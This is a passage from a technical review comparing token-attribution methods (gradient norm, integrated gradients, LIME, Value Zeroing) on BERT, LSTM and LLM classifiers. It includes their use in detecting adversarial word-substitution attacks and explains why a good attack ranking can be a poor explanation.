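Integrated gradients should in theory improve on gradient times embedding, because it can detect a word whose effect has levelled off. With the LSTM, it did improve the results for the context shortcut. With BERT, using zero vectors as the neutral starting point gave the same results as gradient times embedding, while using [MASK] raised the overall average from 44% to 66%. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference. Both versions scored well below the gradient norm, which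 needs only one gradient computation.

LIME was the most consistent method across the two classifiers, but it performed poorly on long texts. For the context shortcut in IMDB reviews, a reader would have to check an average of 97 words in LIME's ranking for BERT to find both tokens, compared with 2 in the gradient norm's ranking. LIME also performed better with [UNK] as the placeholder than with [MASK] or deletion. The researchers note that BERT's training on the task included [UNK] but not [MASK], which fits the objection about unfamiliar inputs.

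The test didn't include single-word deletion, and LIME may have done better than deletion would have. The researchers inserted the shortcuts into real reviews and chose the labels at random, so in about half of the film reviews the other words supported the same label as the shortcut. Deleting the shortcut token from such a review might not change the classifier's output, because the remaining words still support that label. LIME can still find the token because it hides many words at once.

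The result for BERT is impressive, but it may overstate how well the gradient norm identifies the words a classifier relies on. Swapping one planted token for its counterpart reverses the label, so the classifier has to be very sensitive at those positions. Ordinary words may influence a classifier without making it so sensitive to changes in them. Each figure also comes from a single trained model, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

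### Finding the words an attacker changed

Adversarial texts also provide a known answer to check rankings against. If an attack flipped a label by changing certain words, at least some of those words caused the error, and a good ranking of the altered text should rank them near the top.

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* uses this idea to detect attacks. Its detector ranks the words of a text, masks each of the top 20 in turn, and measures how far each mask moves the text's representation, which is an average of the model's final vectors. A small LSTM uses these distances and the importance scores to predict whether someone has altered the text. The researchers compared four ways to choose the words: gradient norms, attention, a combination of the two called Grad-SAM, and random selection. They used three datasets, two transformer classifiers (RoBERTa and DeBERTa) and three attacks.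 They also rebuilt TextShield, an earlier detector that feeds several gradient-based scores to four LSTMs, because its official code was unavailable.

| Ranking or detector | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 83.2% | 89.4% | 92.9% | 88.5% |
| Grad-SAM | 79.6% | 85.1% | 89.3% | 84.6% |
| Attention | 72.5% | 79.3% | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| Random | 71.0% | 78.3% | 83.4% | 77.5% |
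| TextShield (rebuilt) | 81.0% | 86.1% | 85.4% | 84.2% |

Altered texts seem to be unstable whichever words the detector masks. Masking moved the representations of altered texts 1.93 times as far as those of normal texts with words chosen by gradient, and 1.88 times as far with random words. The gradient ranking's lead therefore doesn't come from finding words that move the representation more.

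Part of the lead may come from the importance scores the detector receives. Attacks typically stop as soon as the label flips, when the classifier's confidence is low and its loss gradients are large throughout the text. A detector could use these large gradients to recognize an attack without knowing which words had changed. The random ranking lacks this signal because it gives every selected word the same score.

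Comparing the rankings with the words the attacks changed gives better evidence. On Yelp reviews with RoBERTa, the gradient's top 20 included more than 80% of the changed words when an attack changed one to six words. Attention's share fell below 40% on the most heavily altered reviews. Across experiments on AG News, rankings that found the changed words better also detected attacks better (correlation 0.90). This relationship was absent for DeepWordBug's misspellings (−0.10), so finding the changed words can't explain the gradient's success there.

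More elaborate gradient methods didn't help. In one setting (TextFooler attacks on RoBERTa with AG News), integrated gradients with 100 steps reached 82.3% accuracy, while the plain gradient norm reached 88.7%. None of these experiments included a deletion ranking.

### Removal and gradients on large language models

The planted-token test covered only BERT and LSTM classifiers. For large language models, most comparisons again remove or replace tokens. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested Llama 3.1 (8B) and Mistral 7B on sentiment and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Their removal-based method was Value Zeroing, which sets a token's internal vectors to zero and measures the effect. They removed the top-ranked tokens 5% at a time and recorded how often the answer changed. A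 higher score means that influential tokens came earlier in the ranking.

| Data | Llama: Value Zeroing | Gradient | Random | Mistral: Value Zeroing | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.262 | 0.168 | 0.177 | 0.242 | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| SST-2 | 0.346 | 0.274 | 0.287 | 0.349 | 0.283 | 0.290 |
| BoolQ | 0.249 | 0.296 | 0.229 | 0.258 | 0.306 | 0.234 |

Value Zeroing won on sentiment, where the plain gradient was no better than random, and the gradient won on BoolQ. A reverse test that added tokens back gave the same winners on every dataset with both models. The gradient's wins are more informative because the test favours scores based on removal. Huang and Chan write that Value Zeroing should in theory set the upper limit on such tests if they measure changes in probability. But it hides one token at a time, while the test removes many, so it can miss evidence that a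 passage states twice. This may be why it lost on BoolQ, though the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

They also found a flaw in a softer test that hides tokens at random according to their scores. A method with higher average scores keeps more of the text, which makes its explanation look more sufficient. On IMDB, random scores kept an average of 80 words and Value Zeroing kept 8. When Huang and Chan made every method keep the same expected share of the text, the gradient and Value Zeroing were almost tied on sufficiency. On comprehensiveness, each did better with one of the two models, while the other did slightly worse than random.

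Other recent comparisons are narrower. Shilpika and colleagues compared their averaging method with single-token removal, LIME and gradient times embedding on six models with under 2 billion parameters, and report that their method was usually the best or close to it. But they used only seven prompts, and their tests replaced tokens, which suits their method because it also scores tokens by replacing them. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that integrated gradients found explicit slurs and similar terms in hate speech but missed words whose importance depended on context. Masking the tokens it ranked highest still greatly reduced accuracy, so a ranking can do well on a removal test while leaving out much of what a model uses.

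*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used token rankings to diagnose 60 failures by language models. Altering the tokens that a plain gradient ranked highest fixed 58 of the failures (96.7%). Altering the tokens ranked highest by either of two methods that trace the output's score back through the layers fixed all 60. The study's direct comparison didn't include a removal-based score.

### Why a good attack score can be a bad explanation

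An attacker wants to know which word to change, while someone debugging a classifier wants to know which words it used. The answers differ when the attacker's options are limited. PWWS, the best ranking in the synonym tests, gives a word without permitted synonyms a score of zero, however heavily the classifier relies on it. A different thesaurus would therefore change the explanation of the same classifier.

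The two goals also call for different scores when words are redundant. If "moving" and "touching" are each enough for a positive label, a faithful explanation should name both, but an attacker who may change only one word gains nothing by changing either. Deletion gives both words low scores because removing one leaves the other in place. Those scores suit this attacker, but a developer who relied on them would miss the classifier's main evidence.

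Strange inputs matter less in an attack than in an explanation, where the classifier's reaction to them could be misleading. An attack that turns words into "unknown" can exploit that reaction whether it comes from the lost information or from the strangeness of the input.

In the experiments on BERT, the gradient norm was slightly worse than the placeholder ranking at guiding synonym attacks but was the best score for finding planted shortcuts. Ranking errors also matter more for a developer who reads only the top few words than for an attack that can test replacements and move on to the next word.
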